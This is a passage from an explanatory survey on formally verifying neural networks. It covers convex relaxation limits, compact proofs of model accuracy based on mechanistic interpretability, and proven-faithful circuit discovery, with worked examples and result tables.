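The triangle relaxation does not give exact bounds for the maximum of two numbers, which a network can compute as y + ReLU(x − y). If both numbers lie between 0 and 1, the relaxation gives an upper bound of (x + y + 1)/2, which reaches 1.5 when x = y = 1, although the maximum never exceeds 1. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* reports that every finite ReLU network for this function has this problem if the analysis relaxes each neuron separately.

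Enclosing all the neurons in a layer together doesn't solve it either, as Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) show in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*. The absolute-value network gives a smaller version of their example. For x between −2 and 2, the pairs (p, q) after the ReLUs lie on two line segments, one from (0, 0) to (2, 0) and one from (0, 0) to (0, 2). The smallest convex shape containing both segments is a triangle that includes (1, 1), which the network never produces. If a later layer computes |p − 1| + |q − 1|, the true minimum is 1, but the method can only prove that the result is at least 0.

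Mao and colleagues prove that this gap can be arbitrarily large and that enclosing any fixed number of layers together doesn't remove it. The bounds become exact if the analyst splits the inputs into suitable regions or adds ReLUs that leave the network's function unchanged.

The leading verification tools combine tight bounds with splitting. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest with 25 sets of problems. In each problem, a tool has to prove a property of a network or find a counterexample within a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a correct result and loses 150 for a wrong one, because a verifier that sometimes certifies false properties is of little use. The winner, α,β-CROWN, propagates linear bounds through the network and splits the cases it can't settle. One competitor, NNV,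 also has a method that scales better to large networks, but its guarantees are only probabilistic.

Kaulen and colleagues still call neural network verification an open problem. The property researchers study most is local robustness, which means that small changes to a particular input don't change the network's answer. Proving this image by image doesn't require explaining how the network works.

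### Turning a description into a proof

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, use a description to prove something about a network's behaviour as a whole. They look for a number b such that

average score over the input distribution ≥ b,

where the score is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A proof has two parts. One is a computation on the network's weights that produces b. The other is a mathematical argument that this computation never overestimates the accuracy of any network with the same architecture. The argument is short, so they measure the proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the computation.

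An analyst can prove a lower bound on a network's accuracy without understanding the network, either by noting that accuracy is always at least 0 or by running the network on every input to get the exact accuracy. A good description of the network should allow a proof that is much shorter than checking every input and gives a much higher bound than 0.

#### Finding the largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers, each with a single attention head and no MLP, to return the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. On average, the transformers were right on 99.92 per cent of the 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible sequences.

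The description has two steps. The head attends more to larger numbers, then copies whatever it attends to. Increasing a number by 1 multiplies its attention relative to the other numbers by about 3.44. In the sequence 49, 49, 50, 49, the 50 therefore gets 3.44/(3.44 + 3), or 53 per cent, of the attention, slightly more than the three 49s combined. Copying is less reliable for numbers below about 7, but only about one sequence in 7,000 consists entirely of such numbers.

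The description leaves out some parts of the network, such as the small effect of a number's position and a direct path from the last number to the output. Setting the effect of position on attention to zero hardly changed the accuracy. But the proof has to assume the worst values the omitted parts could take, rather than rely on their average effect. Gross and colleagues compare this to an ablation designed to do as much damage as possible.

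They wrote 102 proof strategies and ran them on all the networks. The table shows some of them, with averages over the 151 networks.

| Proof | Operations | Proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Cubic: check sequences with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic: also treat the smaller numbers as a group | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, with shared variables minimised separately | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

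The cubic proof relies on attention taking a weighted average. To cover the sequence 10, 20, 50, 30, it checks simpler sequences such as 10, 10, 50, 30 and 20, 20, 50, 30. If the network is right on all of these, it is also right on the original sequence. The proof is called cubic because the number of cases grows with the cube of the number of possible inputs. It takes about four million times fewer operations than running every sequence. It fails to certify about 790,000 sequences, although the networks get only about 13,000 wrong.

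The sub-cubic proofs use more of the description. If attention grows steadily with the size of a number, numbers far enough below the maximum should matter little, so the proof can assume the worst case for them instead of checking each one. This cuts the computation by another factor of about 16 but lowers the proven accuracy by 25 percentage points.

#### Bounds that forget what they share

The last two rows of the table use the same description of the network but differ in how they bound a sum whose parts depend on the same variable. For example, the smallest value of 10y + (z − 10y), where y and z are each 0 or 1, is 0. Minimising the two parts separately gives 0 + (−10) = −10, because the first part uses y = 0 and the second uses y = 1. The interval bound on x − x was loose for the same reason.

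Moving the predictable part of the second term into the first fixes this. The second term averages 0.5 − 10y over z. Adding this average to 10y gives 0.5, and the rest of the second term, z − 0.5, is at least −0.5. The two lower bounds now add up to 0, the exact minimum. In the sub-cubic proofs, this step doubled the proven accuracy.

The difference was even larger in another pair of proofs, where Gross and colleagues replaced the direct path with a simpler approximation. The proven accuracy was 0.0003 per cent with a standard bound on the remaining error and 63.3 per cent with a better one.

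#### Whether better understanding gives better proofs

Gross and colleagues measure how much a proof leaves unexplained by counting the free parameters needed to describe the network's behaviour if the proof's structural assumptions are correct. The count is about 2³⁰ for running every sequence, 2¹⁴ for the cubic proof, and about 2¹³ for the sub-cubic ones. Shorter proofs therefore tend to reflect more understanding, although the count depends on the same assumptions that make the proofs short.

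They also compared different networks under the same proof strategies. Some of these strategies assume that attention depends on a single direction, the size of each number. This assumption is only approximately true, and the networks that fitted it better tended to have tighter bounds. For one strategy, the fit accounted for 41 per cent of the variation in tightness. This comparison is more direct evidence that faithful descriptions give tighter bounds, because the length of the proof stays the same.

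### Errors without structure

The hardest part of a compact proof is bounding the error that remains after an analyst has described everything with a recognisable pattern. The attention scores in Gross and colleagues' networks come from multiplying four matrices. Replacing the product with a simple approximation causes only a small error. But when they approximated each matrix separately, which would have made the proof shorter, the proven limit on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the resulting bound on accuracy was useless.

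The separate errors mostly cancel when the matrices are multiplied, but a proof can't assume this without a reason. For example, a list of 10,000 numbers, each 0.01 or −0.01 with no pattern, could have a sum as large as 100, but the sum typically has a magnitude of around 1. Proving that a particular list has a small sum requires adding it up, which is the kind of work a short proof is supposed to avoid.

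Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, understandable reason why such errors stay small. If so, better interpretability alone won't be enough to prove useful bounds in these cases. An analyst could describe every meaningful part of a network correctly and still have no short proof that the rest has little effect on the output.

### Modular addition and other groups

Some networks have leftover errors with enough structure to bound. In Yip and colleagues' networks for modular addition, the neurons approximate an integral by adding up rectangles under a curve. The error depends on how wide the rectangles are and how steep the curve is.

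This becomes a proof in an idealised case where N neurons have evenly spread phases, so each rectangle has a width of 2π/N. The slope of the curve in Yip and colleagues' integral is at most 2 for any two inputs and any possible answer. Each rectangle's error is therefore at most 2(2π/N)²/4, and the total error is at most 2π²/N. With 500 neurons, this bound is about 0.04, or 6 per cent of the integral's largest value, 2/3.

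This limit holds for all 59³ = 205,379 combinations of inputs and answers in a network that adds modulo 59, and it can be computed without running the network. A trained network's phases are not perfectly evenly spaced, so the proof also has to measure the gaps between them, which takes one pass through the neurons. The description shortens the proof because it explains why the errors are small for every input at once.

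Modular addition is a group operation, a rule for combining two elements into a third. Another group operation combines two reorderings of a set of objects by doing one after the other. The result can depend on which reordering comes first, so the operation can't be represented by adding angles on a circle, which gives the same result in either order. A proof for modular addition therefore doesn't carry over directly.

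### Circuits with guarantees

Proofs can also help an analyst choose a circuit. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, search for circuits whose outputs stay close to the full network's throughout a continuous region of inputs. With everything outside the circuit C fixed at chosen values, they require

‖C(z) − N(z)‖ ≤ δ

for every z within a small distance of the given inputs, where N is the full network. To check this, they join the circuit and the network into one larger network with a shared input. A standard verifier can then determine whether the two sets of outputs ever differ by more than δ.

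Their basic search starts with the whole network and tries removing one component at a time, restoring it if the removal fails the check. They compared this with a version of the search that checks sampled inputs instead. The components are neurons for the handwritten digits and image filters for the rest.

| Images | Size, sampled check | Sampled circuits that held throughout the region | Size, proven check | Time for proven check |
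|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Handwritten digits | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

The sampled check took less than a second on average, but most of the circuits it accepted exceeded the tolerance δ on some nearby input. The proven circuits stay within δ across the whole region by construction and need only a few more components. This comparison counts a circuit as a failure if it exceeds δ on even one input in the region, however slightly, so the percentages don't measure how often or by how much the sampled circuits exceed it.

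Hadad and colleagues also vary the values outside the circuit. They require the circuit to work with any values the network produces there on a continuous range of inputs, rather than with those values fixed at zero or at their averages. Between 33 and 63 per cent of the circuits found with zeros or averages met this stricter requirement. The circuits they proved to meet it were about the same size. Ordinary faithfulness scores are hard to compare because they depend on the choice of ablation, and this kind of guarantee removes much of that dependence.

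#### When removing two components works but removing one doesn't

A search that removes one component at a time can stop too early. In an example from Hadad and colleagues, a network combines several values with XOR and returns x₂. The circuit containing x₂ and two copies of x₁ gives the right output because the copies cancel. Removing either copy makes the output wrong, but removing both leaves a smaller circuit that still gives the right output.

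This can't happen if adding components to a faithful circuit always leaves it faithful. Hadad and colleagues prove that their combined requirement has this property, provided that the outside values cover at least the range of inputs on which the circuit is tested and include mixtures of activations from different inputs. A circuit that works with all these values already works with the ones that an added component would compute. The simple search then ends with a circuit from which no group of components can be removed.

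The resulting circuit may still not be the smallest possible. Small groups of components whose removal from the full network breaks the guarantee give a lower limit on circuit size, because every valid circuit must contain at least one member of each group. In some runs, the simple search found a circuit of the minimum size.

The proofs cover what a circuit computes in a region, but not what its components mean. They also cover only the neighbourhoods of the inputs in one batch, and the search produces a separate circuit for each batch.

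### Whether a tight bound shows that a description is faithful

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends using compact proofs to judge explanations, because they reward accuracy and simplicity together. A proof also has to start from the network's actual weights, so an analyst can't use a false claim about them as a premise. Interchange interventions and the four conditions lack this safeguard.

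But a valid proof doesn't have to follow the network's own steps. Let p = ReLU(x) and q = ReLU(−x). One of them is always zero, so pq = 0 and

(p + q)² = p² + q² + 2pq = p² + q² = x².

Since p + q is never negative, it equals √(x²), the absolute value of x. This short proof gives an exact result, but it uses squaring and a square root, which the network never computes.

A loose bound is also weak evidence against a description. Better algebra raised the sub-cubic proofs' bound from 34.9 to 70.2 per cent without changing what the analysts believed about the network. Comparing two descriptions fairly would require the best proof that each allows, and nobody can be sure they have found it.

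The accuracy bounds also concern how often the network gives the right answer, rather than how often it agrees with the description. A proven accuracy of 95 per cent doesn't explain any of the network's mistakes. An analyst could instead prove a bound on the mismatch rate by scoring the network against the description's answers, but the same difficulty with leftover errors would arise.

Sampling currently gives better estimates of typical accuracy than the proofs do. If one of the networks answers 300 random sequences correctly, we can be 95 per cent confident that its accuracy is at least 99 per cent, which is higher than the cubic proof's bound of 95.3 per cent. But the proof's bound is certain. The proof also identifies particular sequences on which the network can't fail, so an analyst can recalculate the bound if some sequences become more common.

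### Larger models

None of these methods is close to covering a modern language model. Gross and colleagues' networks have one layer and 64 possible inputs at each position. With a vocabulary of 50,000, a cubic proof would have about 10¹⁴ cases, and the argument about weighted averages applies only to a single attention layer without MLPs. Unstructured errors can also compound with each additional layer. Hadad and colleagues' method relies on verifiers that are still too slow for the largest models.

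A proof also needs a precise definition of a right answer, which is easy to give for "return the largest number" but not for "don't mislead the user." For language models, analysts might have to settle for narrower properties, such as a limit on how far a circuit's probabilities can differ from the full model's.

Gross and colleagues suggest estimating how unexplained errors combine in a typical case instead of bounding the worst case. Such an estimate might treat errors as unrelated unless they have a known connection. For the list of 10,000 numbers, it would give about 1 instead of 100, without adding them up. However, the estimate does not hold for every input, and it would be most misleading when a single unusual input disrupts many components at once.
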